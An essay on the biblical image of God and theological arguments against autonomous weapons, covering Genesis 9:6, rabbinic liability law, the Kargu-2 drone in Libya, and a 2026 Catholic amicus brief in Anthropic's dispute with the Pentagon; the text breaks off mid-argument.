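# The Image of God and the Case Against Letting Machines Decide to Kill in War

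## The image of God, its three readings, and what an autonomous weapon is

In the first chapter of the Bible, God makes human beings in his own image. Theologians call this idea *imago Dei*, and Jews and Christians have long drawn moral conclusions from it, above all about killing. In recent years churches, theologians and religious scholars have brought it into the debate over weapons that can find and attack people without a person choosing each target. Many argue that because people are made in God's image, machines should not decide who dies in war.

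Those who cite the image of God against autonomous weapons do not all mean the same thing by it or object to the same part of the killing. Some start from what a killer owes to a person who bears God's image, while others ask who may hold the power to decide to kill. To judge either argument, a reader needs to know what the biblical text contains, how theologians have read it, and what the weapons do.

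### The text

The Old Testament scholar J. Richard Middleton (1994), in *The Liberating Image?*, translates the opening of Genesis 1:26 as "Let us make humanity in our image, according to our likeness". God then gives humanity rule over the fish, the birds, the livestock and the earth, and verse 27 adds that he created them "male and female". Genesis never explains what the image is.

The rest of the Bible does little to explain what the image of God is. The Old Testament returns to the idea only in Genesis 5:1 and in Genesis 9:6, the verse that links killing to the image. In the New Testament, two passages speak of God creating people in his image, while the others call Christ the image or describe its renewal in the church. Middleton (2015), in *Image of God*, points out that both of the later Genesis verses follow the story of humanity's first sin, so people still bear the image after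 sinning. This matters in war, where the person targeted may have done serious wrong. Theologians use the term ontological dignity for the worth a person has simply by existing, whatever he or she can do or has done.

The text gives so little detail that interpreters had a lot of room. Drawing on an earlier survey, the biblical scholar D. J. A. Clines (1968) showed in *The Image of God in Man* that each writer defined the image by the view of humanity current in his own age. Ambrose identified it with the soul, and Athanasius with rationality. The theologian Hendrikus Berkhof, quoted by Middleton, remarked that from such readings "one could write a piece of Europe's cultural history".

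### Three readings

Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist who also writes theology, sorted most of these interpretations into substantive, functional and relational readings, and applied this division to artificial intelligence (AI) in her book *In Our Image* (2002). She gives a shorter version in *Creating in Our Own Image* (2002). Herzfeld built on Paul Ramsey, who wrote of a "substantive" understanding of the image in 1950, and Douglas Hall, who used a twofold scheme in 1986 that she expanded to three.

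On the **substantive reading**, the image is something humans possess, usually reason, free will or conscience. Augustine, writing in the early fifth century, looked for it in the rational soul because he wanted something permanent. In *On the Trinity (Book XIV)*, he found a faint likeness of the Christian Trinity of Father, Son and Spirit in the soul's memory, understanding and will. He argued that reason may be sluggish in one person and strong in another, but the human soul "is never anything save rational or intellectual". People can therefore deface the image until almost nothing of it shows, but they still have it.

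Thomas Aquinas gave the reading a tighter argument in the thirteenth century, in *Question 93. The end or term of the production of man* of his *Summa Theologiae*. He reasoned that a likeness makes something an image only if it lies in what distinguishes the original's kind. In his view, all creatures resemble God in existing, some also in living, and a few in knowing and understanding. This last resemblance is the closest, so only creatures with an intellect bear the image. The others show a "trace" of their maker, as ashes are a trace of fire.

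Aquinas held that all people bear the image of God, because the aptitude for understanding and loving God belongs to the nature of the mind, though only some people actually come to know and love God. He also held that angels bear the image more perfectly than humans do, since their intellects are more perfect. On his account, then, a being needs an intellect to bear the image, but it need not be human. Anyone who uses Aquinas to argue against autonomous weapons has to show that no machine has an intellect in his sense. That may well be possible, but it takes a further argument that the verse does not supply.

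The substantive reading lost ground in the twentieth century. Critics objected that it splits mind from body, and Old Testament scholars pointed out that *tselem*, the Hebrew word for image, often means an idol, a visible and solid thing. Herzfeld found its strongest remaining defenders among evangelical writers.

On the **functional reading**, the image is an office in which humans represent God by ruling and caring for creation. The main evidence comes from Israel's neighbours, who called their kings images of gods. CBE International's *The Image of God as a Statement of Mutuality* gives examples. In an Egyptian text, the god Amon-Re calls Pharaoh Amenhotep III "my image, whom I have put on earth" and gives him the earth to rule. An Assyrian text calls King Tukulti-Ninurta I "the eternal image" of the god Enlil. Genesis looks like a grant of royal office when read beside these texts, and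 its command to rule comes immediately after the mention of the image.

Gerhard von Rad, the German Old Testament scholar who did most to spread this view, compared humanity to the statues that kings set up in provinces where they did not appear in person. His comparison gained some support in 1979, when excavators at Tell Fekheriyeh in Syria found a ninth-century BC statue of a ruler. Its inscription refers to the statue with words closely related to the Hebrew for both "image" and "likeness". Middleton thinks the king himself, as the living image of a god, is the more important parallel. He also stresses that Genesis gives every man and woman a title that Egypt and Mesopotamia gave to kings, a change he calls a "democratization of power".

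In 1994 Middleton reported a "virtual consensus" for the functional reading among Old Testament scholars, with a few important dissenters. One was James Barr, who objected in his Gifford Lectures that it fits Genesis 1 better than the later verses. Adam's son is in Adam's image, which has little to do with ruling, and it isn't obvious why the point of Genesis 9:6 should be the shedding of an office-holder's blood. Barr's objection is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the functional reading to killing, because Genesis 9:6 is the verse they most need.

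The office also has a limit. God gives humanity rule over animals and the earth, but the theologians Engelhardt and Kessler (2024) observe in *The ethical debate about the use of autonomous weapon systems* that this grant leaves out fellow humans. Genesis 1 by itself gives nobody authority to kill a person, so anyone making a functional argument about war has to find that authority elsewhere. Other critics worry that talk of dominion excuses violence. Middleton replies that the God of Genesis 1 creates without fighting anyone, unlike the gods of the Babylonian creation epic *Enuma Elish*, and shares power with his creatures. If that God is the model for the office, the humans who hold it are expected to act in the same way.

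On the **relational reading**, the image lies in the relationships God created people to have, with him and with one another. The Swiss theologian Karl Barth, its most influential advocate, heard in the text's "Let us make" a conversation within God, an "I" addressing a "Thou", and took "male and female" to show the same pattern among human beings. He concluded that the image is the fact that God addresses people, and that they meet one another, as an "I" meets a "Thou", and he denied that it consists "in anything that man is or does" (quoted in Herzfeld).

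Emil Brunner, another Swiss theologian, emphasized responsibility, which he understood as the human being's answer to God's call. The German word for responsibility, *Verantwortlichkeit*, contains the word for answer, *Antwort*. Brunner wrote that responsibility "is not an attribute; it is the substance of human existence", a passage that Engelhardt and Kessler bring into the weapons debate.

Scholars disagree about what Barth took the image to be. Middleton says that Barth, like Brunner, saw it as a capacity to hear God's word and respond to it. Herzfeld insists that for Barth the image is the relationship itself, not the capacity for one. A capacity is something a person has, so Middleton's version moves back towards the substantive reading and raises doubts about whether a newborn or a soldier in a coma bears the image. In Herzfeld's version, God's side of the relationship could be enough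 for them to bear it.

The relational reading is weakest in Barth's exegesis. Many Old Testament scholars read "us" as God addressing his heavenly court, as he does in Isaiah 6:8, and Middleton remarks that Barth accused others of reading their own age into the verse and then did so himself. The relational reading still became dominant among systematic theologians, who build doctrine from more than one passage. So the two disciplines that know most about the subject mostly give different answers, and a church document that appeals to "the image of God" without explaining it could be relying on any of the three readings.

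Herzfeld added the observation that AI researchers had divided along similar lines. Early programmers treated intelligence as a property, the manipulation of symbols by rules. Later ones cared about function. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, for example, examined 200 million moves a second and made no attempt to think like a human player. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, makes intelligence a matter of relating. Herzfeld preferred the relational view, partly because of a 93-year-old friend who could no longer do much but was, Herzfeld wrote, still in the image of God. It is hard to account for this on a purely functional view, which also invites the fear that machines that do our work will replace us.

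She was writing about AI in general, but the conditions she drew from Barth for a real encounter also bear on weapons. Each party must look the other in the eye, speak and listen, give help and accept it, and do so gladly. More recently, Dorobantu (2022) warned in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that moving away from the substantive reading does not protect theology from challenges by technology, since human-level AI could call the functional and relational readings into question too.

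### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in 2012, the first with official standing, and later writers keep returning to it. *Truth, Lies and New Weapons Technologies*, by the theologian Esther Reed (2021), quotes a more detailed description of the mechanism from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. Something in the surroundings triggers the weapon by matching a "target profile", which is "a generalised approximation of a type of target". People write the profile in advance, and whoever activates the weapon need not know which particular object or person will match it.

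This sets an autonomous weapon apart from a remotely piloted drone, whose human pilot may sit in another country but still watches the target and decides whether to fire. Software that only recommends targets does not make a weapon autonomous either, because a person still chooses which of them to attack, even if the recommendation is bad and the choice hasty.

Between these cases and full autonomy lie some intermediate arrangements. Engelhardt and Kessler use a scale of five levels by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini:

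- At level 1 a human selects the target and starts the attack.
- At level 2 a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
- At level 3 the program selects the target, but a human must approve the attack.
- At level 4 the program selects and attacks while a human supervisor can override it.
- At level 5 it does so with no further human involvement.

Engelhardt and Kessler place the centre of the moral debate at the step from level 4 to level 5. The American definition draws the line one step lower and counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. The lower line has some merit, because an attack at level 4 no longer needs a person's approval, as it does at level 3. It goes ahead unless a person stops it in time, so a distracted supervisor has the same effect as a consenting one. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires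 at anything moving in a set area. A commander can turn it off, but the entry treats it as fully autonomous because a human is far less able than the machine to watch and react.

The same entry counts Israel's Iron Dome as an autonomous weapon. Iron Dome tracks incoming rockets by radar and shoots them down, so the standard definition covers some weapons that do not target people. Arguments from the image of God apply only to autonomous attacks on human beings, so they do not rule out a machine that destroys rockets.

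### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known possible case of such an attack comes from the Libyan civil war. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives into its target and explodes. An operator can fly it manually, or it can steer itself by machine vision.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which reports to the Security Council on breaches of the arms embargo, described an offensive that the government in Tripoli announced on 27 March 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It identified the attackers as "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the second kind. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity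 between the operator and the munition". The panel held Turkey responsible for bringing the Kargu-2 into Libya.

The panel's wording does not establish that a machine hunted people on its own, though journalists and ethicists took this as possibly the first such case. "Or" leaves open which kind of drone struck which convoy. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do, not whether any Kargu-2 was in that mode when it attacked. Good Faith Media's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Raise Moral Questions* (2021), a Christian commentary, rightly called it unclear whether a human operator was in control. The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously at all, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

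The panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted at the time. Some readers thought it did because of a phrase about "significant casualties". An article in the ICRC's online casebook applies the phrase to Haftar's forces, though its writer also concedes that the panel did not explicitly say people died. In the panel's paragraph, the phrase follows a mention of Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, and the rest of the sentence, about using them in a passive electro-optical role, makes sense only if it refers to those systems. Reed acknowledges that the panel said no more about the drone's capability or about civilian casualties, yet writes that "it appears that the machine selected targets and decided to kill". That claim goes further than the evidence supports. The panel's account does support the claim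 that a drone the panel considered capable of autonomous attack was in Libya and took part in the fighting.

### The two arguments

Theological objections to such weapons take two main forms. One concerns the person killed and the other concerns whoever, or whatever, makes the decision. Stated as premises, the **victim argument** runs:

1. Every human being bears the image of God, enemy soldiers included.
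2. Anyone who kills a bearer of the image owes that person recognition as one.
3. An autonomous weapon matches sensor data to a target profile and recognizes nobody.
4. Killing by autonomous weapon therefore wrongs the person killed, even where a soldier could have killed the same person justly.

The **decider argument** runs:

1. Only a being with the standing that the image confers may decide to kill a human being.
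2. A machine does not bear the image and lacks that standing.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, a machine makes the decision.
4. People therefore may not hand the decision to an autonomous weapon.

The religious content is mainly in premise 2 of the victim argument, which needs an account of what the killer should recognize, and in premise 1 of the decider argument, which needs an account of what the standing is. Each reading of the image gives a different account. Augustine, Aquinas, von Rad and Barth wrote nothing about autonomous weapons, so the entries below are inferences from their readings.

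| Reading | Victim argument, premise 2: the killer must recognize... | Decider argument, premise 1: the decider must have... |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | a rational soul that can know and love God | reason, conscience and free will |
| Functional | a representative of God on earth | an office that God has entrusted to humans |
| Relational | a person whom God addresses, and a fellow human being | a place in relationships where God and others can call it to account |

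On the substantive reading, the decider argument depends on what machines can do. If a machine ever had reason and conscience in the full sense, premise 2 would be hard to defend. The functional reading avoids this problem because an office depends on appointment, and no amount of skill makes a clerk a judge. But people can delegate offices. Von Rad compared the image of God to a statue that stands in for an absent king, and a defender of autonomous weapons could say that the weapon stands in for an absent commander. Engelhardt and Kessler answer with Brunner's idea of responsibility, that humans represent God and must answer to him. They find it inconceivable that God would accept answers from a "representative of his representative, a robot". So they use the relational reading to support the functional one.

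Premise 3 of the decider argument is open to attack on any reading, because it may be wrong to say that the machine decides. According to *Warfare*, today's weapons are still tools, and a human operator has already decided to use them. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology whom Engelhardt and Kessler discuss, objects to using words like "decide" and "brave" for robots because, he argues, algorithms only compute. But if the commander decided only to activate the weapon, and the machine decided nothing, then a particular person is dead and nobody decided that he should die. Anyone who accepts premise 1 will find that at least as troubling, and can restate the argument as a demand for human control, meaning that a person must understand, decide on and answer for each use of lethal force.

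The victim argument also has a weakness. Its premise 2 sets a high standard for soldiers as well as machines. Barth's first condition for an encounter was to look the other in the eye, but much killing in modern war happens far out of sight. A defender must either require a less demanding kind of recognition or accept that the argument condemns more than autonomous weapons.

### A small literature

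Few theologians have worked through these steps in print. Engelhardt and Kessler, writing in the South African journal *Verbum et Ecclesia*, searched the literature and reported a lack of in-depth study of autonomous weapons in theological ethics. They based this finding on a 2021 study for the German parliament by Koch and Rinke, at the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, so it is partly second-hand. They also chose their own theological sources largely from the evangelical and conservative side. Reed's article on the just war tradition had already appeared, and the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, with its argument from recognizing a person, came later. Still, theologians have produced far less on these weapons than lawyers and philosophers have, and much of the religious case has to be pieced together from statements, briefs and speeches that often refer to "dignity" without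 mentioning the image of God.

The article also shows that the doctrine need not lead to support for a ban on autonomous weapons. Engelhardt spent decades developing missile and air-defence systems for a German company before turning to theology. He and Kessler cite the image of God in Genesis 9:6 as the ground of an unconditional right to life, and they conclude that moral responsibility must stay with humans. But because they rank the protection of life above dignity, they call a ban premature while nobody has refuted the claim that such weapons could spare more lives than soldiers do.

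## Genesis 9:6: the verse that links killing to the image of God

Anyone who argues from the image of God to a rule about weapons has to deal with Genesis 9:6, which is part of God's speech to Noah and his sons after the flood. God has just permitted people to eat animals, though not with the blood still in them, and he then turns to human blood. In the English Standard Version, reproduced in Ref.ly's *Genesis 9:5–6*, God says in verse 5 that he "will require a reckoning" for human lifeblood "from every beast" and from man. Verse 6 continues, "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed", and gives as the reason that "God made man in his own image".

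In verse 5, God demands the reckoning. According to the translators' notes in Biblia's *Genesis 9:5–6*, the Hebrew verb, *darash*, means to require, seek or exact, and the text literally calls the person killed the killer's "brother". This was true in the story, since everyone alive after the flood belonged to Noah's family, but according to the notes it also supports the idea of a wider brotherhood of humankind. Verse 6 gives people a part in the reckoning, if the usual English translation is right.

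### "By man" or "for the man"

The phrase "by man" is a single word in Hebrew, *ba-adam*, which joins *adam*, "man", to a prefix that can mean "by", "in" or "for". If the prefix means "by", human beings must put the murderer to death. But it can also mean "in exchange for", as it does in the "life for life" of Deuteronomy 19:21, and then the line means that the murderer's blood shall be shed in exchange for the man who was killed.

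Ancient translators disagreed about it. According to Tanakh.info's comparison of the old versions, *Genesis 9:6*, the Greek Septuagint has the murderer's blood shed "in return", and the Latin Vulgate leaves the word out. Neither mentions a human executioner, but the Aramaic Targum Onkelos adds witnesses to the crime and judges to pass sentence.

The poetic structure gives some support to the "exchange" translation. TIPs' *Translation commentary on Genesis 9:6* points out that the second line essentially reverses the order of the first, from "sheds, blood, man" to "man, blood, shed." If the second "man" mirrors the first, it should refer to the same person, the one who was killed. But a poet could just as easily have used the word for the victim in the first line and the punisher in the second. Most English versions have "by man" or something close to it, and the grammar allows both translations.

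The decider argument, that only a bearer of the image may decide to kill, depends on the translation "by man". In the other translation, the verse requires death for murder but doesn't specify who should carry it out, so it has no bearing on whether a machine could. The victim argument works with either translation, because in both a human life is so valuable that only another life can make up for taking it.

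Even "by man" is weaker than the "*only* by man" that the decider argument requires. The passage most naturally contrasts man with God, who demands the reckoning in verse 5 and leaves people to carry it out in verse 6. The TIPs commentary adds that the verse does not specify how the murderer is to die. A court that used a guillotine would have obeyed it. A reader can fairly conclude that people are answerable for carrying out the sentence, but the verse leaves open how much machinery may stand between them and the death.

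### What the image explains

Interpreters have disagreed about what the last clause of verse 6, which begins with "for", explains. It may explain why murder is so grave, in which case it refers to the image of God in the victim. Or it may explain why human beings, who would otherwise have no right to take a life, may execute a murderer. In that case it refers to the image of God in the judges, who act for God because they represent him.

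The surrounding verses suggest that the image is the victim's. God has just allowed Noah's family to kill animals for food, and the image explains why they may not do the same to one another. But the clause about the image comes directly after the death penalty rather than the crime. Rashi, the eleventh-century French rabbi whose commentary is still the standard one among Jews, linked it to the penalty. In his note, printed in WideTorah's *Genesis 9:6*, he says that if there are witnesses, "you" must put the killer to death. He gives the image of God as the reason but does not say whose image he means.

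James Barr objects to the functional reading because it would be odd for the verse to be about shedding an office-holder's blood. Reading the clause as a grant of authority would answer this objection, because the office would then belong to the judge and the verse would be about what it entitles the judge to do. This reading would also supply the authority over human life that Genesis 1 leaves out. The clause could mean that the same status both protects the victim and empowers the court. That version suits the decider argument best, but the authority it confers is authority to punish murderers.

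Verse 5 is a problem for both arguments. God demands a reckoning from animals, which do not bear his image. Whatever being called to account for a death means, it can happen to a creature without the image. A defender of the decider argument therefore cannot simply say that only image-bearers answer for killing. The best reply is that an animal is punished for killing but does not answer for it, since nobody asks it for reasons. That seems right to me about animals, but it makes the argument depend on the capacity to give reasons rather than on the image, and the verse never mentions that capacity.

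The passage raises a different difficulty for the victim argument. An animal, like an autonomous weapon, cannot recognize the image of God in anyone. Yet God requires the same reckoning when an animal kills a person as when a person commits murder. The passage gives no sign that the animal's victim has suffered a worse wrong than the murderer's, so the claim that death by machine is worse needs other support.

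### From the murderer to the enemy soldier

Genesis 9 concerns murder and its punishment, but an enemy soldier is normally neither a murderer nor a convict. The most careful attempt to extend the verse to soldiers comes from Nadav Berman, an Israeli scholar of Jewish thought and former tank commander. *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Berman 2020) names creation in the image of God as the first biblical principle that bears on these weapons, and treats the ban on unjustified killing as its main consequence. It then quotes Genesis 9:6 in the "by humans" translation to show that the Bible expects human agents to kill even murderers. On this reasoning, if a murderer is owed a human executioner, a soldier who has committed no crime is owed at least as much.

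Berman adds a similar argument about animal slaughter. Jewish law requires a human to slaughter animals, even as some European states move towards automated slaughterhouses. He infers that the law would be at least as strict about taking human life. This holds only if the slaughter rule exists out of regard for the animal's life. If it is a ritual condition for eating the meat, it is much harder to extend to killing people.

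The inference from the murderer also has a weak point. A court that sentences a murderer has him in custody and can take its time, but a soldier under attack has neither advantage. Jewish law treats the soldier's position under a different rule, which allows a person to kill, without a trial, a pursuer who is about to take a life. Berman accepts this. He also sets aside static defensive systems, in which he includes landmines and surface-to-air missiles, as apparently permissible and even obligatory in self-defence. But no human selects the person who steps on a landmine, so someone who allows landmines for defence cannot also hold that Genesis 9:6 requires a human decision behind each death. Berman's case against offensive weapons therefore has to rest on more than the verse.

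### The goring ox

The Bible does have a law for deaths caused by something that is not a person. Exodus 21:28 orders that an ox that gores someone to death be stoned, and it clears the owner. But if the ox had a habit of goring, and the owner had been warned and failed to keep it in, verse 29 orders that the owner die too. Verse 30 lets him pay a ransom instead. Numbers 35:31 denies that option to murderers, so even the warned owner is guilty of something less than murder.

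Later rabbis built a general theory of liability on this distinction between a harmless animal and a forewarned one. Nevins (2019) applied the theory to machines in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, a formal legal opinion that the law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement approved by 18 votes to none. He began with the Talmud's rule that a person who sends someone else to do wrong is not legally liable, because the agent should have obeyed God instead. Two rabbis limited the rule. Ravina held that it applies only where the law binds the agent, and Rav Sama only where the agent could have refused. Their test case was a courtyard, which can "acquire" goods that land in it but has no duties and cannot refuse an order. Nevins concluded that today's machines are in the same position, so liability stays with the person who used them.

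Some of the animal precedents point the other way. A man who sets a dog on his enemy does something forbidden, but he is not legally the direct cause of the bite, because the dog directs its own action. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, reasoned from such cases that passengers in self-driving cars should not have to pay for accidents they could not have foreseen. By that reasoning, the more independently a machine acts, the less responsible its user is. Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein saw this danger years earlier and warned that "a skilled and brilliant thief could commit a perfect crime" by indirect means, a worry Nevins shared.

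The goring ox is a good model for a weapon that kills the wrong person, because both defeat the purpose of the person responsible for them. The comparison isn't needed when a weapon kills the soldier it was meant to kill, since the user is clearly responsible. But a commander who knows that a system sometimes mistakes farmers for fighters has been warned, and if he releases it among farmers, he is in the same position as the ox's owner in Exodus 21:29. The law requires that owner to keep the ox in but doesn't forbid him to own it, so the comparison supports strict control and personal liability but not a ban.

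The Mishnah, the rabbinic law code of around AD 200, requires a court of 23 judges to try the ox, the same number that tries a person in a capital case. This rule fits the decider argument better than anything in Exodus. Rabbi Eliezer thought people should kill a dangerous wolf or lion on the spot, but Rabbi Akiva wanted the court to try nearly all such animals first, and the codes follow him. Onkelos's judges and Rashi's witnesses reflect the same view, that killing "by man" means killing after human beings have weighed the evidence.

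Nevins based his rule for weapons on this. In a passage that Berman quotes, he requires human approval for any use of force that will kill people, with operators on duty around the clock to authorize even defensive attacks, because Jewish law is so cautious about the evidence needed to justify a killing. His rule for defence is stricter than Berman's. His argument is about evidence, and it connects to the image of God only by inference, through the old readings of Genesis 9:6 that read a court into the verse.

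### Two rabbis on the dignity of the enemy

Shlomo Brody, an Israeli-American rabbi who writes on military ethics, does start his argument from the image of God. His essay in Sapir, *Jewish Ethics in the Age of Autonomous Warfare* (2023), opens in September 2003, when Israeli intelligence learned that the whole leadership of Hamas was meeting in a three-storey building in Gaza. A bomb large enough to destroy the building would have killed dozens of civilians. The army's chief of staff, Moshe Yaalon, urged the prime minister to call off the strike, while Avi Dichter, who headed the security service, thought it was proportionate. Israel fired a smaller missile at the third floor, but the meeting was on the first and the men escaped.

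Brody asks whether an autonomous drone should make such a decision, and calls the broad use of such weapons "a terrible moral mistake". He lists nine values that Jewish sources apply to war. The first is the dignity of every human being, "friend and foe alike", for which he cites Genesis 9:6. Others include courage, national honour and a leader's special duty to his own people. None of the nine always takes priority, so someone has to judge which should prevail in each case, and Brody thinks no algorithm can be relied on to do that.

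So the image is one consideration among several for Brody, and his deciding argument is about what he calls moral accounting. A person who orders a strike must be able to justify, before and afterwards, why he put one value above another, and must learn from having done so. Brody grants that machines might produce results as defensible as ours, and that a convention could settle who is legally liable. But he argues that this reckoning would be lost if machines made the decision. The word "reckoning" recalls Genesis 9:5, although Brody's proof text is Genesis 3:22, on knowing good and evil.

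Brody's argument is vulnerable where it depends on machines being unable to explain themselves. Nevins mentions research into systems that can report how they reached a result, and observes that people understand each other well enough without inspecting each other's brains. If a weapon could give its reasons, Brody would have to say that reasons are not an accounting unless someone answers for them. He would probably be right, but his argument would then rely on a view of what persons are, and it would depend more on the image of God than it does now.

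Mois Navon, an Israeli rabbi who spent decades as a computer engineer, comes to the opposite conclusion. He wrote a 2023 essay on battlefield dignity, which he discussed in an interview, AI and Faith's *Autonomous Weapons and Battlefield Dignity*. A summary of his lecture on the same subject on his website, Divrei Navon's *Ethics & AI*, calls the common belief that using autonomous weapons violates human dignity "a category error". His later article, *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing* (2025), makes a different argument. He grants in its abstract that a machine cannot recognize a person's inherent worth, and that letting it kill therefore treats people as objects and violates their dignity. But he argues that Jewish law ranks the preservation of life and social harmony above dignity, so armies and police forces need not refrain from using these weapons.

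These are separate replies to the victim argument, and they have different weaknesses. If dignity is out of place on the battlefield, then no weapon violates it there, and it is hard to say what is wrong with humiliating or mutilating an enemy. The 2025 reply avoids this problem by treating the wrong as real but outweighed by the lives saved, much as Engelhardt and Kessler rank life above dignity. It therefore depends on autonomous weapons actually saving lives. Navon's "dignity" may also not mean the image of God. According to the abstract of *Human dignity in the Jewish tradition*, the Hebrew phrase for human dignity, *kevod ha-adam*, hardly occurs in classical Jewish sources and came into the language under modern European influence. A Jewish writer may be willing to rank something above that modern idea but much more reluctant to rank anything above the image of God.

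### Does the argument lead to pacifism?

A critic can ask why a soldier may kill a bearer of the image if such killing is so terrible that a machine may not do it. Genesis 9:6 gives the start of an answer. On either translation, it prescribes death for a murderer, who also bears the image, so the image does not forbid all killing. Berman says that his position is not pacifist and that Jewish tradition permits and sometimes commands killing in self-defence.

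Christians who accept just war make a similar reply. In *Delegating Death*, the Anglican essayist cadoyle argues that the image of God gives killing a moral weight that nobody can remove or pass on, and that the rules of just war exist to keep that weight on a human conscience. The essay takes its central question from Genesis 4:9, where God asks Cain, "Where is your brother Abel?" Even a soldier who killed lawfully can be made to answer that question, but a machine cannot.

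This reply works for the decider argument, which limits who may choose to kill and leaves open whether anyone should. It works less well for the victim argument. The same essay relies on Charles Raven, an Anglican biologist and pacifist who thought modern warfare had made just war theory obsolete, and it describes a long loss of contact between killer and killed that began well before computers. Artillerymen in the American Civil War fired at positions, and bomber crews in the Second World War flew at thirty thousand feet. A victim argument that requires the killer to face the victim does not amount to pacifism, but it implies that much of what armies have done since 1861 was wrong.

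### Can so short a text carry a rule about weapons?

Another objection is that the Hebrew Bible contains too little about the image of God, which it never mentions after Genesis 9. The laws of war in Deuteronomy 20 cover conscription, offers of peace and sieges without referring to it. Berman concedes that neither the Bible nor early rabbinic law contains a systematic ethics of war, or the modern rules that protect civilians and require proportionate force. Without even a rule to spare civilians, the Bible is an unlikely source for one about target-selection software.

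The thinness of the text also leaves room for unexpected readings. Nevins cites David Seidenberg's *Kabbalah and Ecology*, which extends the image of God beyond humanity to the earth's ecosystems. Few theologians would go so far, but the premise that a machine does not bear the image also comes from readers rather than from Genesis itself.

One reply to this objection is that interpreters can disagree over whether the image is reason, office or relationship and still agree that it makes human bloodshed a matter for God, since this is the one practical conclusion drawn from it in Genesis. That agreement is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make killing easier, but it doesn't settle whether to ban autonomous weapons, require human approval, or treat them like an ox that its owner must keep under control.

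Berman replies that Jewish law was never meant to be taken from the text alone. He cites the twentieth-century rabbi Eliezer Berkovits, who held that the codes of the past cannot cover every new circumstance, and he argues that the Bible gives an orientation for later interpreters to apply. The Mishnah had already done this when it taught that whoever destroys one life destroys, as it were, a whole world, a saying that Berman traces to the creation of humanity in God's image. The reply is fair for Jews, and for Catholics, who also give authority to a tradition of interpretation. It is harder to accept for Protestants who want their rule from scripture alone. For everyone, it means that the prohibition, if there is one, comes from the interpreters as well as from the verse.

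## The Catholic theologians' court brief of 2026: the argument from moral judgment

Catholics looking for a rule about weapons can draw on a long tradition of moral reasoning about war as well as on Genesis. In March 2026 fourteen Catholic scholars applied that tradition to autonomous weapons in a brief to an American court. They argued that the rules of just war require a human being to judge each use of force, so a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself cannot meet those rules. The brief never mentions the image of God, but the substantive reading of the image, which locates it in reason, free will or conscience, can explain one step of the argument that the brief leaves unexplained.

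### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The case began with a disagreement over contract terms. Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, makes the large language model Claude, which American intelligence and defence agencies had used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept its bans on those two uses.

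On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a status that lets the government bar a company from defence contracts over risks such as spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth went ahead with the designation.

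Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

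Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. He noted that the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

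The dispute was over how far the government may go in penalizing a supplier, and Judge Lin accepted that the department can buy its AI from whomever it likes. Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are wrong, so the case could be won or lost without the theologians' moral argument.

### What the brief argues

Fourteen scholars filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington court on 16 March. Such a brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer a court their views. OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown* had reported their support on 13 March. Four of the fourteen wrote the substance of the brief: the moral theologians Charles Camosy and Brian J.A. Boyd, the philosopher Joseph Vukov, and Brian Patrick Green, who teaches engineering ethics. They made clear that they did not speak for the Catholic Church.

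The brief of the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) is short, at about 2,600 words, and much of it concerns surveillance. Three numbered paragraphs deal with weapons. The main argument is in paragraph 7, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. An act of violence in war is just only if it respects discrimination and proportionality, the rules against targeting civilians and against causing harm out of proportion to the military aim.
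2. To respect those rules, a human being must make "a particular judgment" about proportionality and another about the immunity of noncombatants.
3. These judgments are "prudential—not mere pattern matching", so the output of a machine cannot take their place.
4. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight, so no human makes the judgments.
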